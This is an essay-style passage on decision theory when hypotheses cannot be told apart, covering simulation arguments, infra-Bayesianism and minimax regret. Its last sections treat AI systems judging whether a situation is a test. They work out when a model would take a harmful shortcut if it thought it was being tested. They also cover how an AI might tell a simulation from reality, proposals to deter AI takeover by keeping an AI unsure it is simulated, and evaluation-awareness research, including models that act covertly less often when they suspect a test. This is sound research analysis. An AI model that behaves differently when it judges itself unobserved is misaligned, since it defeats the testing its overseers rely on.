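Most people will find the subjectivist standard too permissive. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a demon is deceiving her has made no mistake by this standard, and nothing that happens will change her mind. The subjectivist can reply that her belief does little harm, because she expects the same experiences as everybody else and so still looks both ways before crossing the road.

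That reply fails when a decision depends on facts that nobody will observe. If the owners of the lost ship gave the crew's survival a probability of one in a million, they wouldn't send the capsule, and a subjectivist would have no complaint as long as they were sincere. We would rightly criticise them. Other ships have lost their radios, and rescuers later found out how many of the crews had survived. Owners who think this ship is like those should base their probability on that record. They could deny the resemblance and still be coherent, but few people would honestly deny it.

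When direct evidence can't settle the odds, the best way to set them is often to look at how similar cases turned out. This requires cases in which someone did learn the truth. There are plenty of those for ships, medical histories and even strangers' secret numbers, but nobody has such a record for whole universes.

### Denying that there are two hypotheses

De Finetti connected probabilities with bets, and a bet between two inseparable hypotheses would never pay out. One could conclude that such hypotheses have no probabilities because there is no real difference between them. Müller defends such a view about simulations and calls it *algorithmic idealism*.

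Müller thinks the question of what an observer should expect to experience next is more basic than the usual question in physics of what the world is like. He calls the full pattern of information that makes up an observer at a given moment the observer's *self state*. His first postulate is that everything true of an observer at that moment depends on this pattern alone, not on where in some external world the pattern occurs. His second is that the chance of each possible next state is whatever a universal method of induction would predict from the present one. In his simplest model, that method is Solomonoff's. To avoid depending on a reference machine, he accepts only predictions that hold for every universal machine.

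On this view, an observer with exact copies is the pattern that all the copies contain, not one particular copy that doesn't know which it is. Saying "I am in base reality" or "I am in an accurate simulation of it" is a category mistake, and neither statement is more correct than the other. Müller therefore rejects the last step of the simulation argument, which infers that we are probably simulated if simulated people vastly outnumber the rest. He points out that we can learn at most the number of copies from physics. A principle of indifference is a separate assumption.

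He thinks talk of simulations is meaningful when the people outside interfere. Being inside such a simulation makes a difference to what one will see, and we can ask how likely that is. He answers that we should expect life to go on as usual however many simulations there are, because induction extends the regularities of our past into the future. The question loses its meaning only for an isolated simulation, which runs without any interference.

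"The crew is alive" and "the crew is dead" make the same predictions for the lost ship's owners, but they are plainly different hypotheses. Müller can answer that they make very different predictions for the crew. A world and its isolated simulation don't differ in this way, because their inhabitants have the same experiences throughout.

That answer is consistent, but it has some surprising implications. He holds that switching off an isolated simulation would not end the lives of the people in it, since their patterns, and the chances of what comes next for them, don't depend on any particular computer. Anyone who thinks starting a simulation full of suffering people would add to the suffering in the world has a reason to resist this view. The theory is also unfinished. His simplest model assumes observers never forget anything, and he is still looking for a better one.

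### A world and its perfect simulation

The rules give very different answers to the same question. Suppose an observer wonders whether she lives in an original physical world or in an isolated simulation that reproduces it perfectly. On her chosen machine, the program for the original world is 1,000 bits long, and the program for a larger world that contains the simulation is 1,030 bits long. For Huemer's rule, suppose she gives simulations a total prior of 0.1, divided equally among a million kinds. For the counting rule, suppose she knows that the original world exists and that its inhabitants are running 999 perfect simulations of it, each with one exact copy of her.

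| Approach | Odds of original world to simulation | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | About a billion to 1 | The reference machine |
| Spread of predictions | 9 million to 1 | How she divides the prior for simulations |
| Counting observers | 1 to 999 | Giving each copy equal probability |
| Subjectivism | Any odds | Her own opinion |
| Algorithmic idealism | None | The view that the two are not rivals |

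The first and third answers use different background facts, but the two rules also disagree when the facts are the same. Suppose we apply the universal prior to programs that describe the world with 999 simulations and then give the location of one observer in it. A program might need 10 more bits to locate a simulated observer than the original, because picking one item from a list of about a thousand takes that many. Each copy then has 1/1,024 of the original's weight, and all 999 together have 999/1,024 of it, so the odds of being a copy rather than the original are very close to even.

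Adding more simulations would hardly affect this result. Doubling their number adds one bit to the description of each copy's location, which halves each copy's weight, so their total weight stays about the same. But under the counting rule, doubling their number doubles the odds that she is simulated. Her experience would be identical in every case, so she can't use it to decide which rule to trust.

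## Choosing an action when the odds cannot be settled

An agent needs the odds between inseparable hypotheses only if they affect what it should do. They do not if the differences in value between its acts are the same under both hypotheses. This is true when each act has the same value under both, and also when one hypothesis makes every act better by the same amount. For example, the world is better if the creatures on a planet that nobody will ever reach are happy rather than miserable, but it is better by the same amount whether or not the agent takes an umbrella. The agent can therefore ignore the odds that they are happy when it decides whether to take one.

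Even when both hypotheses favour the same act, whether to take it can depend on how probability is divided between them. Suppose an act gains 1 under H₁ and 10 under H₂, but loses 4 under a third hypothesis that has probability 1/2. The act loses 1.5 on average if H₁ has the other half of the probability, but gains 3 on average if H₂ has it.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal case in which the odds matter. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and always sees the same thing afterwards. Under one hypothesis it should always take the first action, and under the other, always the second. The agent can replace the hidden reward with its average over the prior, which leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged. But if it starts at even odds, it can expect only half the reward it would get if it knew the truth, and further experience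 will not narrow that gap.

Kosoy calls this a pathology and proposes that agents should value only differences that some experiment could reveal. That would make strictly inseparable hypotheses irrelevant to action, but it has a drawback, which she illustrates with a robot bodyguard. The robot can save its client only by blocking a bullet and being destroyed. If it observes nothing after its destruction, the proposal treats every future in which it is destroyed as the same, so the robot can't prefer the ones where the client lives. The owners of the lost ship would likewise have no reason to send the capsule.

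### The action threshold

Suppose an AI agent has to free some storage space and finds a database that is either a leftover copy or the live one that a hospital is using. Nothing it can do will ever tell it which. Deleting a copy gains g, deleting the live database costs C, and leaving the database alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that the database is live, deleting it is worthwhile when

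(1 − p) × g > p × C

which rearranges to

p < g / (g + C)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.05 per cent for "live" will delete the database, and one that starts with 0.2 per cent will leave it. If they face the same choice every week for ten years, each will make the same decision every time.

The stakes matter as much as the prior. When the cost C is much larger than g, the threshold is close to g/C, so an agent that underestimates C by a factor of ten sets its threshold about ten times too high.

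### What a test is worth

A test is valuable if its result might lead the agent to a better choice. Its value is the expected value of the best act after each possible result, averaged over the results, minus the expected value of the best act without the test. If "live" and "copy" are strictly inseparable and the agent considers no other hypotheses, every result leaves p unchanged. The best act is therefore the same whatever the result, so the test has zero value and isn't worth even a small fee. If the agent has other hypotheses too, a test may have value, but only because it helps to separate this pair from the others.

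Now suppose the agent can separate the hypotheses by asking the database's owner, who always answers correctly, but the delay lowers its payoff by 0.1. If p is 1 per cent, an agent that doesn't ask will leave the database alone and get 0. If it asks, there is a 99 per cent chance that it can safely delete the database, so its expected payoff is 0.99 before subtracting the loss from delay and 0.89 after. In general, a perfect test raises the expected payoff by the smaller of (1 − p) × g and p × C, before subtracting any loss from delay. With these numbers, asking is better than not asking for any p between 0.01 per cent and 90 per cent, so the agent needs only a very rough estimate of p to decide whether to ask.

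An unreliable test can be worth nothing. Suppose the owner always recognises a copy but mistakes one live database in five for a copy. The answer "it's a copy" then lowers the probability that the database is live from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, which is still above the threshold. The agent would leave the database alone whatever the owner said, so it shouldn't bother to ask.

Some tests do harm themselves. The agent could switch the database off for an hour and see whether anyone complains. If this reveals the truth but costs D when the database is live, an agent that would otherwise leave the database alone should run the test only if

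p < g / (g + D)

If D is 50, the limit is about 2 per cent, so the test is worth running at 1 per cent. If switching off the live database does as much damage as deleting it, the limit returns to 0.1 per cent, and the test is no better than deleting the database.

Kosoy describes a test that spoils the thing it checks. An imaginary AI that wants paperclips pulls levers to control a machine inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see what the machine has made, but this makes the machine's arms flail and ruins the work. The AI can open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but it must keep it closed most of the time to get any paperclips. Other tests lead into what learning theorists call traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. For these, Kosoy suggests an outside adviser who can steer the agent away from every trap the adviser knows about.

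### Sets of priors and the worst case

So far the agent has had a single value for p. It may have no good reason to choose 0.05 per cent over 0.2 per cent, even though its action depends on the choice. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities (*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*). One response is to use a set of priors, as Weatherson did in reply to Belot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* traces the long history of such models.

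The agent then needs a rule for choosing an act using a set of priors. Under the *maximin* rule, it calculates each act's expected value under every prior in the set and chooses the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the agent's priors for "live" range from 0.01 to 1 per cent. Deleting the database has an expected value of 0.90 at 0.01 per cent and −9.01 at 1 per cent. Leaving it has a value of 0 under every prior, so the agent leaves it. It would have made the same choice with a single prior of 1 per cent.

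When evidence cannot separate two hypotheses, the range of probabilities never narrows, so the agent must justify the upper end of the range without evidence, just as it would have had to justify a single probability.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor built a theory of learning on the worst-case rule and called it *infra-Bayesianism*. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor, 2020) starts from the problem that an agent is only part of the world, so it can't expect any of its hypotheses to describe the world exactly. It may still learn something true about part of the world, such as "every other bit is 0". An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of environments, and the agent judges a policy by its expected value in the worst of them. The agent can also spread ordinary probabilities over several hypotheses, in which case it assumes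 the worst only about what each one leaves open.

Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the agent shouldn't average over the set, because averaging produces an ordinary prior. If that prior is wrong about the odd-numbered bits, the agent may fail to learn a simple pattern in the even-numbered ones. The worst-case rule guarantees a minimum expected value as long as the true environment is in the set.

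Updating takes more care than with a single prior. In Diffractor's example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is clearly right, so the two remaining plans differ only in what the agent says after heads.

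| What the agent says after heads | Expected value in COPY | Expected value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers to say "tails" however the coin lands. If the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what it can still earn, each answer pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian update adds back what the coin landing tails would have contributed to the agent's average earnings, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The comparison is then the same as in the table, and the agent says "tails". Kosoy acknowledges that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule.

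Economists encounter the same conflict between plans and later choices. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) uses one prior for what the data can settle and allows every prior for what the data can't. It shows that the best rule chosen before seeing the data generally differs from the best choice afterwards, whereas the two always agree when there is a single prior.

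In its original form, infra-Bayesianism treats two environments as the same if no policy can distinguish them. To apply it to the hospital's database, we have to let the value of an action depend on which hypothesis is true as well as on what the agent observes. If the agent puts no limits on the probability of "live", it will leave the database alone.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a working version on a simpler problem. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better lever also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether its world was risky. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its median loss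 compared with the best policy was 9.6. A Bayesian agent whose prior correctly put the chance of a risky world at 99 per cent did equally well, while one whose prior put it at 1 per cent had a median loss of 609.6. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6 and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior lost 0.4.

The misinformed Bayesian was a weak comparison. The reported losses imply that pulling the lever that gives a reward more often, rather than the other lever, loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. Avoiding that lever is therefore better when the probability of a risky world exceeds 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4 per cent. A Bayesian that knew which lever this was would avoid it if it thought risky worlds even 5 per cent likely, leaving aside what it might learn from the pulls. The experiment shows that a badly wrong prior is dangerous,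 but a moderately cautious one might have been enough to avoid the losses.

The general theory is also at an early stage. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, called the guarantees that researchers could then prove for such agents "pretty weak". *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* raises a moral objection. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory, an agent must act as if no event had negative value, so it can't treat the creation of suffering people as bad in itself. The post argues that infra-Bayesianism in general has the same consequence under some reasonable extra assumptions.

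### Policies that do acceptably under every hypothesis

An agent can also compare acts one hypothesis at a time, without a prior. Statisticians often begin by discarding any rule if another does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. This test eliminates nothing in the database case, because making deletion more likely helps if the database is a copy and hurts if it is live. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove more generally that for a policymaker with normally distributed data, the test eliminates no decision rule, however strange, if even unlimited data might not reveal whether a new policy does good or harm.

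*Minimax regret* is more selective. The regret of an act is how far it falls short of the best act for the true hypothesis, and the rule minimises the largest possible regret. Yata (2021) considers it a reasonable choice when a prior is hard to settle on (*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*). Leaving a copy has a regret of 1, and deleting the live database has a regret of 1,000. If the agent deletes with probability q, its expected regret is 1 − q if the database is a copy and 1,000q if it is live. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, so the rule tells the agent to delete with probability 1/1,001.

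The agent should therefore delete the hospital's database with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave a wide enough range open, infinitely many rules achieve minimax regret, and all of them randomise for at least some data. They also identify the rule that randomises least often, because policymakers may find it difficult to randomise.

A simpler approach is to look for a policy that does acceptably under every hypothesis. Suppose the agent could also archive the database, moving it to cheap storage from which the hospital could restore it. Archiving gains 0.8 if the database is a copy and loses 2 if it is live. It is better than deleting if p is above 0.02 per cent, and better than leaving the database alone if p is below 29 per cent. An agent that knows only that p is between 0.1 and 10 per cent can therefore choose to archive without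 a more precise estimate.

| Rule | Choice between deleting and leaving | Choice if archiving is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior, p = 0.05% | Delete | Archive |
| Single prior, p = 1% | Leave | Archive |
| Maximin, p from 0.01% to 1% | Leave | Archive |
| Maximin, p from 0% to 100% | Leave | Leave |
| Minimax regret | Delete with probability 0.1% | Archive with probability 36%, otherwise leave |
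| Regret of at most 2 under each hypothesis | Leave | Leave or archive |

Adding the archive option changes more of these answers than changing the rule does. When the odds are unknowable, an agent may do better to look for an option like this than to refine its prior. A written norm that an AI model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks a situation is real is also a policy of this kind. But there may be no acceptable option, and someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable. Archiving would fail if the limit were 1.5 instead of 2.

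### Excessive caution

Critics usually object that maximin gives up too much to avoid unlikely disasters. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says that it is in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions, including one for worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same action in those cases.

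Maximin can even lead an agent to ignore useful evidence. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' main example, a government has trial results for a new policy from other countries and knows roughly how much the effect at home could differ. Under maximin it keeps its existing policy whatever the trials show, even benefits so large that the new policy would almost certainly help. This is because the government has to choose its rule before seeing the results, and under any rule that sometimes allows adoption, misleading trials could lead it to adopt the policy when the policy does harm.

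Regret rules are less extreme than maximin because they also count missed benefits. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) studies a rule based on the square of regret, under which a policymaker treats a fraction of the population. The fraction rises with the estimated benefit, but more slowly when the data leave a wider range of effects possible. The policymaker therefore hedges by staying closer to half, whereas under maximin she would treat nobody.

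### Incomplete preferences

An agent with a set of priors can avoid maximin's pessimism by using a more permissive rule. Troffaes (2018) compares several in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. *E-admissibility* permits any act that is best under at least one prior in the set, and *maximality* rejects an act only if some other act is better under all of them. With p between 0.01 and 1 per cent, both rules permit either deleting the database or leaving it. If archiving is also possible, both rules reject leaving the database, because archiving is better than leaving it under every prior in the range. Neither rule chooses between archiving and deleting.

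This is different from finding two acts equally good. If the agent were indifferent between deleting and leaving, a bonus of 0.05 for deleting would be enough to make it choose deleting. Here the bonus makes no difference, because leaving is still better if the probability is 1 per cent and deleting is still better if it is 0.01 per cent.

Critics object that such an agent can make a series of permitted choices that leads to a certain loss. Suppose it plans to delete the database and collect the bonus. It switches to leaving the database alone, then to deleting it without the bonus, and the rules permit both switches. It is now 0.05 worse off than under its original plan, whichever hypothesis is true. The agent can avoid this by remembering the plan it gave up and refusing any option that is worse than that plan under every hypothesis, but it then needs a rule that covers its past choices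 as well as its present options.

### Small probabilities of enormous losses

The threshold g/(g + C) shrinks towards zero as C grows. With a possible loss of a billion, the agent should leave the database alone unless it is about 99.9999999 per cent sure that the database is a copy. Anyone can invent a hypothesis with stakes that high, such as that a demon will torture a billion people if the agent deletes the database. If the demon never reveals itself, no evidence will ever count against that hypothesis in particular.

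A prior that favours simple hypotheses doesn't solve this problem. Under the universal prior, 100 extra bits of description reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. But a short program can specify a loss of 10¹⁰⁰, which leaves an expected loss of about 10⁷⁰. Maximin does no better, because it ignores how improbable the demon is within the set. If the set also includes a demon who will torture a billion people unless the agent deletes the file, every act has the same worst case and maximin cannot rank them.

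For a Bayesian, the two demons cancel out only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal, and no evidence can show that they are. An agent could instead limit how bad it counts any outcome as being. If no loss counts for more than 1,000, an act that gains 1 is always worthwhile when the probability of disaster is below 0.1 per cent. But the agent then treats the death of a billion people as no worse than the smallest loss that reaches the limit.

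The agent could also ignore any hypothesis with a probability below, say, one in a million. This rule excludes most demon hypotheses, but its result depends on how the agent divides up its hypotheses. If the agent treats a danger with a probability of one in 100,000 as a single hypothesis, it takes the danger into account. If it splits the same danger into a hundred equally likely versions, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the agent ignores them all.

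## An AI system's beliefs about whether its situation is a test or real

Developers test AI systems in settings that imitate real use, so an agent that finds a hospital's database may have reason to doubt that the hospital exists. How sure it should be that the hospital is real depends partly on how well it can tell tests from real tasks. In the simplest case, it can't tell them apart.

### A switch that leaves no sign

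Suppose a system works through a series of numbered tasks. Its developers throw away its work on the early ones, but from task n onwards they use it, so its mistakes can hurt people. Nothing about the tasks changes at that point, and the system never learns what became of its work. It gives a switch at task n the prior probability

1 / (n(n + 1))

which is 1/2 for the first task, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These are twice the indicator light's weights, and the first m of them add up to m/(m + 1).

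The hypotheses "the switch comes at task 1", "the switch comes at task 2" and so on are inseparable, so the system's probabilities for them never change. But task m is real if the switch came at task m or earlier, which has probability m/(m + 1). The system should therefore be 50 per cent sure that its first task is real, 91 per cent sure about its tenth and 99 per cent sure about its hundredth, although it has seen no evidence of a switch.

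This is less odd than it sounds, because "this task is real" is about a different task each time. Similarly, someone who knows that a shop opens sometime between nine and ten becomes surer that it is open as she sees the time pass on her watch. Watching the indicator light had the opposite effect because each day the light stayed green ruled out a change on that day, whereas no task rules anything out here.

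If the prior is wrong, nothing will correct it. A system at task 100, when the switch is due at task 10,000, is 99 per cent sure that its current task is real, though it is still a test. If the system gave a 20 per cent probability to the developers never using its work, its probability that the current task is real would approach 80 per cent but never exceed it, even if they had been using its work for years.

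A prior that is only finitely additive leads to very different beliefs. Suppose the system thinks de Finetti's lottery picked the task at which the switch comes. Then the probability that the switch comes by task m is 0 for every m, so at each task the system is certain that the switch will come but hasn't come yet.

| Task | Probability that it is real, ordinary prior | Half ordinary, half lottery | Lottery prior |
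|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.4995 | 0 |

Suppose every task offers a shortcut that gains 1 if the task is a test and loses 1,000 if it is real. By the action threshold, the shortcut is worth taking only if the probability that the task is real is below about 0.1 per cent. The system with the ordinary prior never takes it. The system with the lottery prior takes it every time and expects to gain a million from the first million tasks, but it also knows that it will eventually start losing 1,000 per task and never stop.

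The AI system would see no reason to protect itself by setting a deadline after which it would take no more shortcuts. Whatever deadline it considers, it is certain that the switch comes later, so it would expect the deadline only to make it miss some safe gains. Like Elga's agent, it trusts each of its judgments while knowing that such judgments will eventually be wrong.

Countable additivity prevents this, but it doesn't make the system cautious from the start. If the system's prior probability of a switch by task m is m/(m + 10,000), it would take the shortcut on the first nine tasks. The probability reaches the threshold at task 10, and the system would refuse after that.

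### Without a task counter

A language model usually doesn't know how many tasks it has done. If it keeps no memory between conversations, each one might be its first or its billionth. Suppose it knows only that it is somewhere in a series of ten tasks, with the ordinary prior for the switch. Under Elga's rule for self-locating belief, it should give each position equal probability. Its probability that the current task is real is then the average of m/(m + 1) for m from 1 to 10, or about 80 per cent. The rule fails if the series is endless, as it did for infinitely many copies.

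More generally, if a model's situation matches T test episodes and R real ones, and it can't tell any of them apart, the probability that it is in a real one is

R / (T + R)

If a model can't tell tests from real conversations, how sure it should be that its situation is real depends on how many there are of each. Suppose a developer runs a million tests on a model, and the model also has a billion conversations with real users. If the model knows nothing else about its situation, it should be 99.9 per cent sure that it is talking to a real user.

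But the system can also use the content of the conversation as evidence. Suppose the conversation gives it a chance to do something disastrous, and that this happens in 10,000 of the tests but only 10 of the real conversations. The probability that it is in a real one is then 10/10,010, or about 0.1 per cent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about its own tests. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details were. A model therefore has the strongest grounds for thinking that nothing is at stake in the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

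The shares also depend on what the model counts. If a typical test takes ten times as many steps as a typical real conversation, counting steps instead of conversations makes the odds of a test ten times higher. A model can avoid part of this problem by choosing one policy for all the episodes it can't tell apart. If it takes the shortcut in all of them, it gains g in each of T tests and loses C in each of R real episodes, so the policy is worthwhile if

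T × g > R × C

This is the same as requiring R/(T + R) to be below g/(g + C), so the model reaches the usual threshold without having to decide whether it is probably in a test or a real conversation. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the total gain from 10,000 tests exactly equals the total loss from 10 real conversations. With a loss of a million, the shortcut would be a terrible policy, even though 999 in every 1,000 episodes would still be tests.

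### Could developers keep an AI unsure?

Some people hope to use this kind of uncertainty as a safeguard. An AI that would otherwise try to seize power might hold back if it suspects that its developers are watching and can shut it down. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the usual plan. Developers train the AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times, hoping that when it reaches the real world, it will wonder whether this is just another simulation.

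*The Reverse Basilisk*, an online forum post by Dunning K., describes how such an AI might reason. The AI has already found itself in one simulation, so it knows that simulations exist, and it can't tell how many more there are above it. If it turns on humans in any of them, someone will switch it off. It may do better to behave well forever and pursue its own goal only as far as that allows.

MIRI's supplement replies that the AI would notice the difference. The real world is large enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from, and contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. Its physical laws are simple enough to look like those of a complete world, unlike the rules of a video game. The real world also responds in ways that are hard to fake. If a superhuman AI makes a clever trade on the stock market, people reacting to it may make a billion trades within a day,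 and developers less clever than the AI would struggle to invent convincing ones.

Commenters on Dunning K.'s post suggest other tests. An AI could wait until it sees the answer to a calculation its developers can't do, such as the prime factors of a certain enormous number. One commenter argues that anyone clever enough to fool a superintelligence could also learn what it wanted by studying its program, so they wouldn't need to put it through a simulation. Another doubts this, because proving that a program is safe might be much harder than building a convincing world for it. That doubt seems fair, but it doesn't help today's developers, who can't do either.

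These replies make a good case that a capable AI could tell its developers' simulations from reality, but they don't show that it could rule out a simulation by someone far more advanced. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, relies on simulators of that kind. He proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, it should use some of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators give it ten real planets if it lets the humans live and, before trying to find out whether they are real, binds itself never to harm them. Otherwise, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

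An AI that takes over our own world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants only to turn planets into paperclips. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if the Earth is real and gains ten if the Earth is simulated, so it should spare the Earth if the probability of such a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This is the action threshold again, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 10 from taking the Earth. *Alignment by default* gives a much lower threshold, based on Yudkowsky's estimate that leaving the Earth its sunlight would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a superintelligence's income. If the superintelligence would lose everything by failing a test, a probability of about one in two billion that it was being tested would be enough reason to spare the Earth.

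Soares had objected to earlier versions of this idea, and Matolcsi quotes several of his arguments. One is that humanity may have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, the few civilisations that succeed could not provide even a single star for all those that fail. Matolcsi answers that the AI should count every civilisation roughly like ours, including those whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, and that many of them may have had better chances. Successful civilisations could also run more simulations to make up for being rare.

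A commenter points out that an AI that wins could also run simulations, ones that reward AIs for sparing no one. If it expects to win far more often than humans do, it can commit more resources to this than they can. Matolcsi replies that the reward takes up most of the resources, not the simulation. Many people would give up more than one planet to save the Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally would not give up more than one planet to get one. Other commenters doubt that the survivors would keep a promise made by their frightened ancestors. Someone else replies that even a 50 per cent chance that they would is enough to persuade the AI.

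MIRI's supplement concedes that a superintelligence might worry a little about simulators beyond the visible universe, but argues that there is no reason to expect them to favour AIs that treat humans well, since some alien might be just as upset if the AI *failed* to kill the humans. This is the problem of the two demons from the previous section. It is most serious for the version with the lowest threshold, because if a one-in-two-billion chance of kind simulators is enough to make an AI spare us, an equal chance of cruel ones is enough to cancel the effect.

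Matolcsi answers that some humans have publicly said they want to run such simulations and nobody has promised the reverse. That is a real reason to favour kind simulators, and his post is partly an attempt to supply it. Still, no observation could settle the odds for an AI in a good enough simulation, so the odds it assigns depend on its prior, and developers don't know how to choose a superintelligence's prior. An AI might also refuse to take the argument seriously, as many shrewd people do. Matolcsi lists this among the ways his proposal could fail, and he doesn't recommend relying on the proposal.

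### Inseparable or only hard to tell apart

For present systems, the usual question is whether a particular conversation or task is a test or real. It is possible, though unusual, that no evidence could separate the two hypotheses. The clearest case is a replay, in which a developer takes a real conversation, removes the model's last reply and asks the model for a new one that nobody will use. If the developer picks conversations at random, the model is as likely to receive any given words in a test as in real use, and its reply ends the episode, so nothing it could read or write would separate the hypotheses. Its odds of being in a test should then equal the ratio of replayed to real conversations.

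In practice, developers tend to replay conversations that look risky, so a risky-looking conversation is some evidence of a replay. Replaying old conversations to a new model can also leave traces, because a different model wrote the earlier replies. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether conversations were tests. The models' answers depended on which company's model had originally produced the conversation, even after the judges had replaced the last nine messages with new ones.

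Long tasks are harder to replay. When an agent runs a command or opens a file, it needs a response, and a recording contains only the responses to an earlier agent's actions. Once the new agent does something different, the developer has to simulate the result, and any flaw in the simulation is a possible clue that the situation is a test. In principle, then, evidence could separate most tests of agents from real use, but the agent may not be able to gather that evidence without affecting something outside the test.

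### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to say so, *evaluation awareness*. Li and colleagues report that Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which.

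AUROC, the measure used to score the answers, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

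Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They suspected that a fixed set of questions would suit some models better than others, so they chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. Some questions were direct, such as whether the conversation was a test, and others were indirect, such as whether it seemed to have arisen naturally. The twelve models scored between 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

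We can convert these scores into rough likelihood ratios by assuming that a model's impressions of test transcripts and of real ones follow two bell curves of the same width. A typical test transcript then multiplies the odds that it is a test by about 1.6 at a score of 0.76, and by about 4.5 at 0.89. An agent that starts at even odds and must be 99.9 per cent sure of a test before taking a shortcut would need a factor of about 1,000. If only one episode in a thousand is a test, a factor of 4.5 raises the probability of a test from 0.1 per cent to about 0.45 per cent.

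The models did not seem to reason in this way about how common tests are. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, the models' answers pointed to a test about half the time. So models can rank transcripts fairly well and still suspect tests far too often. The wording of the question may be part of the cause, since asking whether something is a test could make a model more likely to suspect one. This would not affect AUROC if it raised all the ratings equally, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may be uneven.

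Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking unprompted about whether one is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite the 2025 system card (a report on the model's tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1 per cent of the time.

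A low rate of such remarks is hard to interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developers, compares Beam's remarks in safety tests with those in real use. It reports similar rates except in tests of whether users could trick the model into breaking its rules. It adds that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two, but not that they use it.

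It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Li and colleagues cite several works, including Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing its internal signs of test awareness. According to MIRI's supplement, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that the evaluator METR saw the model change its approach to suit the kind of test.

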